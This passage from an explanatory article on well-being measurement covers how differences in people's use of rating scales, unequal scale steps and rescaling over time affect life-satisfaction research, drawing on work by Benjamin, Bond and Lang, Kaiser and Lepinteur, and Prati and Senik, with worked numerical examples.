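Suppose Ben's life satisfaction is 80, which he reports as 60. With his true shifter and stretcher, the formula correctly gives (60 − 60 + 10) / 0.5 + 60 = 80. But researchers have only an estimate of his stretcher.

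| Estimated stretcher | Corrected life satisfaction |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 80 |
| 0.75 | 73 |

An estimate of the stretcher that is 0.25 too low raises Ben's corrected rating by 20 points, while one that is 0.25 too high lowers it by only 7. The correction is therefore biased as well as noisy, even when the errors in the stretcher average out to zero. An estimate of 0.1 would give Ben a corrected rating of 160 on a scale that ends at 100.

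An error of 0.25 is typical. Even with 18 calibration questions, the average standard error of the stretcher was 0.27, nearly as large as the true stretchers' standard deviation of 0.29. With three equally informative questions, the standard error would be about 0.66. King and colleagues' formula for two vignettes on a continuous scale has the same weakness.

Benjamin and colleagues therefore estimate averages, variances and relationships for the whole sample instead of correcting individual ratings. Their methods never divide by one person's estimated stretcher.

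### Correcting averages

Shifts cancel out in the sample average because the average shifter is 0, but stretches may not. Suppose half the sample is at level 80 with a stretcher of 0.5, and the other half is at level 60 with a stretcher of 1.5. If nobody has a shift, the first half reports 70 and the second half reports 60. The average rating is then 65, although the average level is 70. In general, the error in the average rating equals the covariance between stretcher and level, which is negative when people with larger stretchers tend to be less satisfied.

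To remove this error, the researchers subtract each person's average calibration rating from their well-being rating, which cancels the shift. They then estimate how this difference varies with the stretcher, allowing for error in the estimated stretchers, and calculate what the average would be if everyone used the common scale.

The correction changed the average ratings only slightly. Life satisfaction rose from 65.9 to 66.9, and happiness from 66.5 to 67.3. The rating for not feeling anxious stayed at 54.0.

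### Why anxiety changed more than life satisfaction

Researchers more often want to know how well-being varies with income, marriage or religion. For this, Benjamin and colleagues calculate a benchmark for each person, the rating that person would give to something at the sample's average level. The average for life satisfaction is about 67, so Ana's benchmark is 67 and Ben's is 20 + 0.5 × 67 = 53.5. Benjamin and colleagues then subtract each person's benchmark from their rating and relate the difference to income or marriage.

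If Ana and Ben are both at level 80, this leaves 13 for Ana and 6.5 for Ben. The benchmark has removed the shift in Ben's answers but not the squeeze. Comparisons between groups can still be right if the relationship between stretcher and well-being is about the same in every group. The researchers checked this with a second method that doesn't need the assumption, and only nine of 957 coefficients differed clearly between the two methods.

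The table shows the estimated difference in points associated with each characteristic, with the other characteristics held constant.

| | Life satisfaction, raw | Life satisfaction, corrected | No anxiety, raw | No anxiety, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious attendance, one step up on a six-step scale | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Married and not separated | 9.7 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| College degree | 2.1 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
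| Household 2.7 times as large | −2.1 | −2.7 | −1.2 | −2.4 |
| Income 2.7 times as high | 5.1 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

For anxiety, the correction halved the coefficient for religious attendance and doubled the one for household size. The life satisfaction coefficients changed less, and Benjamin and colleagues describe them as barely affected.

The two questions differ because their average ratings are in different parts of the scale. Ana's and Ben's rules cross at level 40 on this scale, so they give the same rating there despite their different stretchers. The average rules of many demographic groups in the sample come together near level 70, close to the average for life satisfaction, and are further apart near 55, close to the average for anxiety. For example, one step up in religious attendance was associated with a benchmark 0.4 points higher at the life satisfaction average and 0.9 points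 higher at the anxiety average. A correction that works for one question therefore can't simply be applied to another.

Kaiser considers the small changes for life satisfaction the paper's most important finding, and good news for the field if it holds up. It would suggest that much of what researchers have learned about income, marriage and life satisfaction holds despite differences in scale use, at least in the United States. But it offers little reassurance about comparisons between countries, because Angelini and colleagues' vignette correction removed most of the gap between Denmark and Italy.

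### How unequal well-being is

Researchers often measure inequality in well-being by the variance of people's ratings, but differences in scale use and random error can both inflate that variance. Benjamin and colleagues estimated the variance without these two effects by fitting a model to the calibration and well-being answers together.

| | Variance of raw ratings | Corrected variance | Fall |
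|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 662 | 274 | 59% |
| Happiness | 606 | 264 | 56% |
| Feeling that one's activities are worthwhile | 555 | 223 | 60% |
| No anxiety | 830 | 370 | 55% |

Only about a fifth of this fall comes from differences in scale use, and the rest from random error. Removing those differences would therefore cut the variance in life satisfaction by about 12%.

The size of the error is also uncertain, because the researchers couldn't separate error in the well-being answers from real differences in well-being. They assumed it was as large as the error in the calibration answers, which they think probably understates it. But when they used repeated well-being answers to remove only temporary error, the variance fell by about half as much as it did under that assumption. The claim that ratings more than double the variance of well-being therefore depends mainly on how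 much of the variation counts as error.

Differences in stretch can also make answers to unrelated questions correlate. People with large stretchers give especially high ratings to things that most people rate high, so their answers to those questions rise together even if nothing in their lives connects the topics. When the researchers looked for common factors behind the 33 well-being ratings, the second factor in the raw data seemed to come from this effect. Questions with higher average corrected ratings tended to reflect that factor more strongly, with a correlation of 0.67.

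### Height and weight as a check

Benjamin and colleagues tested the correction on height because, unlike well-being, it can be checked against an outside measure. They asked people to rate their height from 0 to 100 and, elsewhere in the survey, to report it in feet and inches. If the correction works, the corrected ratings should follow reported height more closely than the uncorrected ones do.

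With both measures in standard deviations, the coefficient rose from 0.49 to 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. Checks on air quality, crime and family finances gave results in the same direction.

These results overstate how much correcting for scale use achieved. The researchers subtracted each person's benchmark but also divided by a standard deviation from which they had removed random error. Dividing by a smaller standard deviation makes the coefficient larger even if nobody's scale use changes. They estimate that ignoring error and scale use makes effects on well-being, expressed in standard deviations, look too small by a factor of about 1.5. If the same factor applied to height, the smaller standard deviation alone would raise 0.49 to about 0.74. The check supports the combined correction, but it doesn't show that differences in scale use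 caused most of the mismatch.

### From circles to happiness

The most direct evidence that scale use carries over from circles to happiness is that people who gave higher average ratings to the circles, lines and maps also gave higher average ratings to their own lives, with a correlation of 0.12. The spread of people's visual ratings had the same correlation with the spread of their well-being ratings. The darkness of a circle has nothing to do with anyone's happiness, so these correlations are good evidence that people bring the same habits to both kinds of question. The correlations are weak, partly because people's lives really do differ.

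Vignette ratings correlated much more strongly with well-being, at 0.39 for averages and 0.46 for spread. People may use the scale more similarly when they rate two kinds of life situation than when they rate a life and a circle. But they may also project their own lives into the vignettes. If Eva imagines that a character's life is otherwise as good as hers, she will rate the character high for the same reason she rates herself high. The correction would then remove some of her real advantage, as standardising did.

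Benjamin and colleagues told respondents to imagine that everything else in their lives stayed the same. In a second survey, they asked about other people instead and left out this instruction, but the correlations hardly changed. They concluded that people fill in missing details from their own lives to a similar extent whether or not a survey tells them to.

The researchers also used the second survey, in which 701 people answered 388 calibration questions on 60 topics, to estimate how much of a person's scale use is general, meaning the same across topics. For each topic, they estimated how well people's scale use on all the other topics predicted their scale use on that one. After they removed random error, general scale use accounted for an average of 56% of the variation near level 70 and 60% near level 54. A correction based on general scale use would therefore leave about two-fifths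 of the differences uncorrected.

The share rose to about 76% when the researchers left out the pictures and some vignettes on public matters such as government corruption. This could mean that people rate life situations in a common way, or that they project their own lives into all the vignettes. All 60 topics were calibration topics, so the researchers still had to assume that the results carry over to ratings of people's own lives.

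### People who answer only 0, 5 or 10

The model also assumes that a straight line can translate one person's ratings into another's, even if neither person's ratings rise in a straight line with well-being. For example, if w is well-being, Ana might report w²/100 and Ben 20 + 0.5 × w²/100. Both ratings curve with w, but Ben's is always 20 plus half of Ana's. The correction can put their ratings on a common scale, but equal steps on that scale may not represent equal differences in well-being. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) found only mild departures from equal steps in experiments.

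Group averages support the straight-line assumption. When Benjamin and colleagues plotted one demographic group's average ratings of the 18 questions against another's, the correlations were between 0.95 and 1. In the second survey, which had many questions, individual ratings also came close to straight lines once the researchers allowed for error. Kaiser found this evidence convincing.

A straight line still describes some people's use of a scale badly. *The econometrics of happiness* (Barrington-Leigh, 2024) studied people who simplify a scale from 0 to 10 by using only 0, 5 and 10. In a large Canadian survey, 9.1% of people who hadn't finished high school rated their life satisfaction 5, compared with 3.7% of those who had completed further education. The less educated group also chose 0 and 10 more often. Barrington-Leigh suggests that people who are less comfortable with numbers simplify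 the scale. In an international survey of 15-year-olds, students with lower mathematics scores also used 0, 5 and 10 more.

He fitted a model with two kinds of respondents, those who use the whole scale and those who use only the three values. The model put 14% of Canadians and 11% of Australians in the second group. These shares depend on the model, because nobody can tell from a single answer of 10 whether a person rounded up or is completely satisfied.

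This kind of rounding can change conclusions about education and income, because it is related to both. In a standard analysis of the Canadian data, people who had finished secondary school seemed less satisfied than others with the same income. When Barrington-Leigh allowed for rounding, they seemed more satisfied, and the estimated effect of income rose by 17%.

Suppose Hal always picks the nearest of 0, 50 and 100, and rates three calibration questions whose averages are 30, 60 and 80. He answers 50, 50 and 100. The best-fitting straight line through these answers is r = 14.5 + 0.92w, where r is his rating and w is the level being rated. The line predicts that he would report about 70 at level 60, but he reports 50. If his own well-being is at 60, he also reports 50, and correcting that rating with the line gives 39, which is further from 60 than his raw answer.

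More calibration questions would give a more precise estimate of the line, but Hal's answers would still rise in steps. Rounding probably affects group averages less, since some people round up while others round down. Barrington-Leigh didn't test Benjamin and colleagues' model, so the effect of rounding on their results is unknown.

A slider doesn't prevent rounding either. Barrington-Leigh describes a computer survey in which people could set a slider to any tenth of a point between 0 and 10. Their answers clustered at whole and half points, although the slider didn't favour those values. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that many of their respondents probably rounded, and they leave the correction to future research.

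### How many questions a survey can afford

The second reviewer for The Unjournal, Alberto Prati, worries mainly about how many questions the method adds to a survey. Few large surveys have room for 18 calibration questions, and he considers two or three more realistic. Even two could be a heavy burden, and he suspects this burden is an important reason why few large surveys have adopted anchoring vignettes.

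Estimating a shifter and a stretcher requires at least two calibration questions. In simulations with at least three, Benjamin and colleagues found no detectable bias in the methods they recommend. But simulated respondents behave much more neatly than people who round, misread vignettes or use the scale differently for different topics, so the simulations only partly answer Prati's question.

The researchers also suggest a way to correct surveys that have no calibration questions. Researchers could include the questions in a large representative survey and estimate how the benchmark varies with age, income, marriage and other characteristics. Others could then use these estimates to correct their own regressions. This would cost much less, but it assumes that people with the same characteristics use the scale in the same way on average in both surveys.

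Both reviewers gave the paper 95 out of 100 overall, but Kaiser wanted tests in other countries and in more traditional survey panels, and a direct comparison with the threshold model. Without that comparison, nobody knows how much the new method would change the results of existing vignette studies. Benjamin (2025) replied in December, in *Authors' response to Unjournal (interim) evaluations*, that a revised paper was still forthcoming and that the authors would consider how few calibration questions researchers can use. The revision will add data from the Understanding America Study, a large representative survey.

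## Whether scale steps are equal and stay fixed over time

Even if Ana and Ben used the scale in the same way, a step from 3 to 4 might cover more satisfaction than a step from 7 to 8, which would distort any average of their ratings. Ana's 7 today might also mean something different from her 7 ten years ago. Vignettes and calibration questions can put different people's answers on a common scale, but they don't make the steps on that scale equal or keep it fixed over time.

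### How rescaling can reverse two averages

Bond and Lang (2016) argue in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (journal version 2019) that surveys with a few answer categories can almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average. They doubt that everyone has the same reporting function, but they grant it for the sake of the argument, which runs as follows:

1. Happiness varies continuously, and an answer such as "pretty happy" covers a range of levels.
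2. The answers put people in order but don't show how far apart they are. Any rescaling of happiness that keeps people in the same order therefore fits the answers equally well.
3. A group has the higher mean on every such scale only if it is ahead all the way along. Whatever level we pick, the share of people above it must be at least as large in that group as in the other.
4. If happiness is normally distributed in both groups, one group can be ahead all the way along only if both have exactly the same spread. Otherwise, the group with the larger spread has more people at both extremes, and some rescaling will reverse the order of the means.

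For example, suppose happiness is normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in group A, and a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in group B. Replacing each person's level x with eˣ (e ≈ 2.718) keeps everyone in the same order but makes the distributions lognormal. Each group's mean becomes exp(μ + σ²/2), where μ and σ are its original mean and standard deviation.

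| | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 1 | exp(1 + 0.5) = 4.5 |
| Group B | 0.8 | 1.5 | exp(0.8 + 1.125) = 6.9 |

Group B now has the higher mean because it has a larger share of very happy people. About 7% of group B are above level 3 on the original scale, compared with 2% of group A. Rescaling makes the step from 3 to 4 twenty times as large as the step from 0 to 1, so these people affect the mean much more.

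A gentler rescaling also puts group B ahead. If we replace x with exp(cx), this happens once c is greater than 0.32, where the step from 3 to 4 is only 2.6 times as large as the step from 0 to 1.

Stretching the top of the scale can't reverse the order of the groups if the one with the larger spread already has the higher mean. In that case, Bond and Lang stretch the bottom by replacing x with −exp(−cx). In an example with three answer categories, they set the thresholds at 0 and 1 and estimate each group's mean and standard deviation from its answers.

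| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Estimated mean | Estimated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Group B | 19% | 53% | 28% | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Group B has fewer people in the bottom category and more in the top one, so it looks happier. But its estimated spread is larger, which implies that its least happy 13% are unhappier than the least happy 13% of group A. Stretching the bottom of the scale with a c of about 1.75 or more therefore makes group A the happier group.

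This difference among the least happy people comes from assuming that happiness follows a normal curve in both groups. Nobody observed it, because these people all gave the same answer, "not too happy". Bond and Lang say that without the assumption, researchers could compare the groups only if the answers were extreme, such as nobody in the happier group choosing the bottom category and nobody in the other group choosing the top one.

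Ordinary ordered probit assumes that both groups have the same spread, which hides the problem. Larger samples don't solve it and only make it clearer that the spreads differ.

### Reversing the Easterlin paradox

In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) retested nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. None held without an assumption about how happiness is distributed.

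One of the nine was the Easterlin paradox, the finding that richer people tend to be happier than poorer people in the same country, but average reported happiness often stays flat over decades of economic growth. Bond and Lang used American answers from 1973 to 2006. Assuming that happiness was normally distributed, they found that its average fell slightly as national income rose, and that the spread of happiness fell too. They could therefore make average happiness rise with income by stretching the bottom of the scale, which gives more weight to the decline in the number of very unhappy people.

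The relationship between income and happiness became positive when c passed 0.68, but it wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level until c reached 2.25. Removing the paradox therefore takes much less rescaling than showing that growth made Americans happier.

Bond and Lang argue that a happiness distribution as skewed as that of American incomes would be just as defensible as a normal one. That seems too permissive, because the shape of the income distribution is weak evidence for the shape of the happiness distribution, and evidence on how people use scales may rule out some of the rescalings they allow.

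### How unequal the steps seem to be

Kaiser and Lepinteur use a number, C, to measure how unequal a scale's steps are. C is the standard deviation of the step sizes divided by the largest value that standard deviation could have. It is 0 if all steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole range.

On a scale from 0 to 10, a C of 0.15 could mean that each step in the lower half covers 0.55 units of satisfaction and each step in the upper half covers 1.45. With a C of 0.30, the steps could cover 0.1 and 1.9 units.

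They estimated C in four ways, using 1,268 people in the United Kingdom:

- **Instructions.** Half the respondents rated their life satisfaction as usual, while the other half were told to treat the steps as equal. Comparing the two distributions gave a C of 0.105.
- **Height.** People rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and later reported their actual height. C was 0.111.
- **Weight.** The same method gave 0.151.
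- **Sliders.** People who had passed a comprehension check used sliders to show how far apart they thought the steps were. 42% said the steps were equal, and the average C was 0.105.

Kaiser and Lepinteur therefore call a C below 0.15 plausible and a C of 0.30 or more unlikely. The four methods give roughly similar estimates of how unequal the steps are, but they differ on which steps are larger, so researchers can't use these results to correct a scale. With the instructions, the steps at the bottom seemed somewhat wider than those just above them, while with height the widest steps were at the top.

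The height and weight tests have a known unit, but they show how people rate their bodies rather than their life satisfaction. The other two tests are about life satisfaction, but they work only if people can tell whether two differences in satisfaction are equally large.

The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that compares ways of improving well-being, also found signs of roughly equal steps in a pilot survey of 128 people in the United Kingdom. Shown several possible patterns, 56.2% said they used the life satisfaction scale in equal steps. The pilot also asked what height, number of friends and income respondents would rate 0, 5 and 10. The table shows the average answers.

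| | Rated 0 | Rated 5 | Rated 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 138 cm | 169 cm | 197 cm |
| Friends | 1.8 | 9.9 | 25.7 |
| Income | £12,352 | £32,888 | £176,960 |

The two halves of the height scale are nearly equal, at 31 and 28 cm. But the upper half is about twice as wide as the lower half on the friends scale, and seven times as wide on the income scale. A few very large answers probably inflated the top income figure, whose standard deviation was £278,397. Even so, the results for height may not carry over to other topics.

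In a report for the Happier Lives Institute, the philosopher Michael Plant gives a theoretical reason to expect equal steps. He argues that respondents want to be understood, so they look for the interpretation of a vague scale that other people are most likely to share, and equal steps are an obvious choice. He tentatively concludes that researchers can compare answers between people and treat them as cardinal, meaning that differences between answers represent amounts.

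A 1988 experiment by the economist Bernard van Praag and colleagues fits this argument. They asked people to match ages to five labels from "young" to "old", and people divided the lifespan into equal intervals of about 15 years.

The institute's own pilot is less encouraging about the ends of the scale, because people agreed less on what a life satisfaction of 10 meant than one would expect if they were settling on a shared interpretation. 34% chose the most satisfied any human could possibly be, and 42% chose the most satisfied they could personally become. The pilot still gave some support to comparability, since the heights that people assigned to 0, 5 and 10 did not seem to depend on how tall they were.

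Plant's conclusion also requires that satisfaction comes in amounts, so that one increase can be twice as large as another. If levels of satisfaction can only be ranked, no survey could show that the steps are equal. Bond and Lang treat happiness as something that can only be ranked, but they point out that their argument also works if happiness has a true scale of amounts that researchers don't know. In that case, evidence about the size of the steps can weaken their objection by ruling out extreme rescalings.

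### How often mild rescaling changes published results

To see how much this matters, Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 papers on well-being in leading economics journals, then searched for the smallest distortion of the scale that would change each result.

| | C below 0.15 | Any distortion |
|---|---|---|
| The sign of an estimate can reverse | 18% | 60% |
| A statistically significant main result can lose significance | 8% | 24% |
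| A non-significant main result can become significant | 30% | 60% |

The search looks for the most damaging pattern of steps for each estimate. People may use a different pattern, so 18% is an upper limit on the share of signs that are wrong because of mildly unequal steps. Also, most of the 28,522 estimates are for control variables that the papers didn't print. Mild distortions almost never reversed the sign of main results that were significant at the 5% level.

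Borderline results were more likely to lose statistical significance. About 87% of results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 lost it under at least one mild distortion, while about 95% of those with p-values below 0.001 remained significant at the 5% level under any distortion.

These percentages depend on assumptions about how happiness varies within each answer category. In Bond and Lang's three-category example, 19% of group B are in the lowest category, against 20% of group A, and 72% are in the lowest two, against 80%. Group B therefore has the higher average whatever increasing numbers we give the three answers, so Kaiser and Lepinteur's method would count this result as irreversible. Bond and Lang can reverse it by assuming that the "not too happy" people in group B are much unhappier than those in group A.

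Kaiser and Lepinteur acknowledge that their method works only if differences within categories do not outweigh differences between them. To check this, they asked people to rate their satisfaction as a whole number and then say where they fell within that category. Using the more exact answers hardly changed the estimated effects of characteristics such as income and unemployment. In three other datasets, they found only two possible violations among 42 estimates.

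This is good evidence for scales with 11 categories, but it is less reassuring for scales with three or four, where each category covers a wider range and people who choose the same one can differ more. Another approach, which Kaiser and Lepinteur credit to Liu and Netzer, uses the time people take to answer. People tend to decide faster when they are far from a threshold, so response times give some information about where they are within a category.

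Comparing medians avoids part of the problem, because rescaling doesn't change who is in the middle. In the lognormal example, the medians change from 1 and 0.8 to 2.7 and 2.2, so group A stays ahead. But the median doesn't reflect how badly off the least satisfied people are, so it can't replace the mean for every purpose.

### Why the size of an effect is less certain than its direction

Policymakers often need to compare the sizes of different effects, such as when working out how much extra income would make up for losing a job. For this comparison, Kaiser and Lepinteur looked at nine papers that estimated the effects of both unemployment and household income. On average, unemployment was associated with well-being 0.39 standard deviations lower, and having about 2.7 times the income (a one-unit rise in its natural logarithm) with well-being 0.16 standard deviations higher.

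Dividing the effect of unemployment by the effect of log income gives the rise in log income that would offset unemployment. Income would have to be 7.4 times as high if the ratio is 2, and 55 times as high if it is 4. With C below 0.15, the average ratio across the papers could be anywhere from 0 to 10.

At a C of 0.15, the steps in one half of the scale can be more than twice as large as those in the other. This can change how the effect of unemployment compares with that of income, because the two may affect people at different parts of the scale. If unemployment mostly moves people between low ratings, widening the lower steps will make it look worse relative to a loss of income that moves people between high ratings.

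The problem extends beyond happiness. Kaiser and Lepinteur also reproduced 23,104 estimates from 16 papers in the five leading economics journals, on topics such as trust, attitudes to risk and political preferences. If any distortion is allowed, the sign could reverse for 58% of the estimates on trust and 44% of those on political preferences, compared with about 41% of those on well-being in the same journals.

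### When one person's scale moves

Even if the steps are equal, ratings from different times aren't comparable if people change what they mean by each number. Economists call this change rescaling. Health researchers use the broader term response shift, which also covers changes in what matters to people.

Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, describe rescaling with a simple formula:

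reported satisfaction = (latent satisfaction − k) / d

Here k is how far the scale has shifted upwards since the first survey, and d is the factor by which its range has stretched. In that survey, k is 0 and d is 1. If k rises to 2, someone whose satisfaction is at level 8 reports 6. If d rises to 1.1 instead, they report 7.3. A higher d moves ratings closer together because the scale covers a wider range of satisfaction.

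Rescaling can make someone appear to have adapted to a misfortune. Suppose Iris's life satisfaction is 8 before an accident and 5 afterwards. She reports 5 at first, but over the next few years she comes to expect less from life, and her scale shifts down by 2 points. She now reports 7, although her satisfaction is still 5, and a researcher might conclude that she has largely recovered.

Rescaling can also hide progress. If Jon's satisfaction rises from 6 to 8 over twenty years while his scale shifts up by 2 points, he still reports 6. Rescaling could therefore explain the Easterlin paradox, because people who get used to living in a richer country may grade their lives more strictly.

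Easterlin preferred another explanation, often called the hedonic treadmill. On this account, people want more as they earn more, so their ratings stay flat because they are no more satisfied than before. With rescaling, by contrast, higher expectations change only how people report their satisfaction.

Both explanations predict the same ratings. According to Prati and Senik, no study has definitively distinguished between them, and both may be partly true. In a study of a New Zealand migration lottery, for example, successful applicants had much higher real incomes than unsuccessful ones but did not report greater well-being. The researchers attributed this to rescaling, but a hedonic treadmill could have produced the same result.

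Studies of serious injury offer somewhat more direct evidence. Prati and Senik describe research in which people with spinal cord injuries changed how they used a quality-of-life scale quite a lot over the five years after the injury. The researchers inferred this from changes in how satisfaction correlated with other characteristics. This method doesn't depend on memory, but it can't distinguish a change in how people use the scale from a change in what they value.

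### Asking people to rate their past

Researchers can try to detect rescaling by asking people to rate their past as well as their present, a method called the then-test in health research. If Jon rated his life a 6 five years ago and now rates that earlier life a 5, he may have become a stricter grader.

*Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports* (Kaiser, 2022) applied the idea to a British survey that interviewed the same people every year. Respondents rated their life satisfaction and also said whether they were more satisfied than a year earlier, less satisfied or about the same. Someone who gives the same rating in both years but says they are more satisfied may have changed how they use the scale.

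Kaiser found that unemployment and widowhood changed people's use of the scale the most. Correcting for these changes mostly left the signs and statistical significance of his estimates unchanged. But answers such as "more satisfied" give only a direction, so they are less useful for estimating how much people's use of the scale has changed.

Prati and Senik instead use people's numerical ratings of their past satisfaction. They assume that people at least partly remember how satisfied they were and rate it using the scale as they understand it today. Suppose a country's average rating is 7 in two surveys, but people in the second survey rate their lives at the time of the first at 6. Their satisfaction then seems to have risen by one point on today's scale.

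To convert this into the first survey's units, Prati and Senik have to assume either that the whole scale shifted or that its bottom stayed fixed while its range stretched. Latent satisfaction in the second survey is 7 + (7 − 6) = 8 if the scale shifted, and 7 × 7/6 ≈ 8.2 if it stretched. They then link the results of successive surveys into an index, much as statisticians adjust incomes for inflation.

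The gap between the two versions grows over time. If ten successive comparisons produced the same answers, the first version would reach 17 and the second about 33. Researchers can therefore use the method to find evidence that satisfaction has risen, even when they can't say by how much.

Prati and Senik applied the method to American surveys from 1959 to 2008. The corrected index rose substantially, roughly in parallel with national income and human development, so the Easterlin paradox disappeared. How closely the index followed income and development depended on the assumption about rescaling.

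Reported life satisfaction stayed surprisingly flat worldwide in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and was no lower in Ukraine in 2023 than in 2018. The method's corrected figures fell in both crises.

In data that followed individuals over time, life events explained 1.5 to 2 times as much of the variation in satisfaction after the correction as before. The effects kept the same direction, except that the effect of having a child became positive. Most respondents also said that what they meant by 0 and 10 had changed at least somewhat, which is more direct evidence that rescaling happens.

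### Whether memory is reliable enough

The correction works only if people remember their past satisfaction well enough, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. In a talk at the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, Prati described answers from more than 27,000 people in the British survey that Kaiser used. Over 12 years, the changes people perceived in their satisfaction often didn't match the changes in their yearly ratings. The features of the scale could not fully explain the mismatch, and recall bias seemed partly responsible.

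A small bias can add up over repeated comparisons. Suppose people always remember their past as 0.2 points worse than it was. If researchers mistake this for a shift in the scale, each comparison adds 0.2 points of false progress, and ten comparisons add 2 points.

Prati and Senik therefore correct for memory error. They assume that people misremember by the same average amount however long ago the period was. Research on memory gives some support for this, and they also ran an experiment in which people recalled their income bracket from one and two years earlier. They used income because the brackets have fixed meanings, so any mistake had to come from memory. But people may remember income and feelings differently.

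Easterlin suggested a more serious problem, which is that people asked how satisfied they used to be may not recall their feelings at all. They may instead remember how much money they had and judge how satisfied they would be with it now. An American who remembers having less would then rate the past lower, even if they were equally satisfied at the time.

This would undermine much of the evidence for the corrected index. The index would rise with national income because people remember being poorer, and fall in wartime Ukraine because they remember peace. Corrected satisfaction would also be more closely related to life events, because people would use those events to reconstruct the past.

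Prati and Senik present their index as what happened to satisfaction if rescaling explains the flat ratings, and they don't claim to have ruled out the hedonic treadmill. Their results show that flat ratings are compatible with large improvements in satisfaction, but are much weaker evidence that those improvements took place.

### Whether shifting scales undermine welfare analysis

Governments increasingly use life satisfaction to compare policies. In the United Kingdom, official guidance encourages civil servants to assess costs and benefits by their effect on life satisfaction. The economist Mark Fabian argued in 2022 that this is a mistake because of what he calls scale norming, in which people adjust the scale as their view of a good or bad life changes. Prati and Senik note that Fabian concentrates on cases where the whole scale shifts.

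Suppose a programme permanently raises participants' life satisfaction from 6 to 8, but they then start to rate the same level of satisfaction one point lower. A later survey would find an average of 7, so officials would credit the programme with only half of its benefit. Another programme with the same effect would look twice as effective if it didn't change how people used the scale.

Comparing participants with similar people outside the programme corrects for shifts in how people use the scale if both groups' scales shift equally, as they might when living standards rise throughout a country. It doesn't help if the programme itself causes the shift. People who win a migration lottery, for example, see a new range of possible lives, while those who lose stay where they were.

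Kaiser's results partly answer Fabian, because correcting for rescaling mostly left the direction of the estimated effects unchanged. Prati and Senik found the same for most life events. But comparing policies also requires the size of each effect. Officials who knew only the direction could still choose the less beneficial of two helpful programmes.

His objection is strongest when a policy changes people's idea of what is possible, or when a comparison covers decades. It can also apply to short studies, although expectations have less time to change. In the American calibration study, how high people rated things had partly changed within about seven weeks.

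## Adding ratings across people

When officials compare policies by average life satisfaction, a one-point gain for Ana offsets a one-point loss for Ben. This makes sense only if a point represents the same amount of satisfaction for both of them, a condition called unit comparability. Correcting for differences in scale use can bring ratings closer to meeting this condition, but people with the same corrected rating may still differ in how much satisfaction they feel.

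### Why shifts cancel and stretches don't

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wanting to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. He has to compare how much each friend would gain, but not how happy each was to begin with. Similarly, adding people's utilities (numbers for how well off they are) requires the same units but not the same zero point. If the number of people is constant, the sum and the mean rank options in the same order.

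Suppose person i's rating is rᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢwᵢ, where aᵢ is their shift, bᵢ their stretch and wᵢ their latent level. If everyone rates two options, X and Y, the difference between the totals is

Σrᵢ(X) − Σrᵢ(Y) = Σbᵢ[wᵢ(X) − wᵢ(Y)]

Each person's shift appears once in each total, so it cancels when the totals are compared. The stretches remain and act as weights, so Ben, whose stretch is 0.5, has half as much influence on the result as Ana, even if he cares just as much.

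Shifts cancel only when the same people rate both options. The average ratings of Denmark and Italy come from different people, so any difference in shift between Danes and Italians becomes part of the difference between the two averages.

Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, treats such conditions as limits on information. If a ranking has to stay the same when we change the numbers in some way, it can't depend on anything that the change alters. Building on Sen's work, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, worked out which rules are left under different limits. They considered at least three options and required a ranking to meet these conditions:

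- **Unanimity.** If nobody is worse off with X than with Y and somebody is better off, X ranks higher.
- **Independence.** The ranking of X and Y depends only on people's levels with X and Y, not on their levels with other options.
- **Anonymity.** Swapping two people's levels for every option makes no difference.

If the ranking must also stay the same when each person's levels are shifted by a different amount and everyone's are stretched by the same factor, adding up the levels is the only rule that works. If each person's levels can also be stretched by a different factor, no rule meets all the conditions, because unanimity and independence leave only dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always decide. A planner who accepts these conditions therefore cannot use sums without some way of comparing units between people.

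### Three people and two gardens

Suppose Kim, Leo and Mia share a house and have to choose between two plans for the garden. Each rates how much they would like each plan, from 0 to 100.

| | Plan X | Plan Y | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 100 | 20 | +80 |
| Leo | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| Mia | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| Total | 190 | 140 | +50 |

The raw sums favour X. Leo and Mia both prefer Y, but Kim's preference looks so strong that it outweighs theirs. This is the right result if Leo and Mia hardly mind which plan they get, but they may care a lot and simply avoid the ends of the scale.

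One response is range normalisation, which rescales each person's ratings so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1. X then gets 1 point from Kim, and Y gets 1 each from Leo and Mia, so Y wins 2 to 1. But this treats Leo's 10-point preference as equal to Kim's 80-point one without any evidence that Leo uses the scale narrowly.

Anchors can provide that evidence. Suppose Kim, Leo and Mia also rate how much the people in two vignettes like their gardens. The person in the first vignette finds the garden a nuisance, and the person in the second happily spends every free hour in it. We can then express each rater's score for a plan as a fraction of the way from their rating of the first vignette to their rating of the second. The table shows two sets of anchor ratings that they might give.

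| | Anchors, case 1 | X minus Y, corrected | Anchors, case 2 | X minus Y, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 0 and 100 | +0.8 | 0 and 100 | +0.8 |
| Leo | 0 and 100 | −0.1 | 45 and 65 | −0.5 |
| Mia | 0 and 100 | −0.2 | 30 and 70 | −0.5 |
| Total | | +0.5 | | −0.2 |

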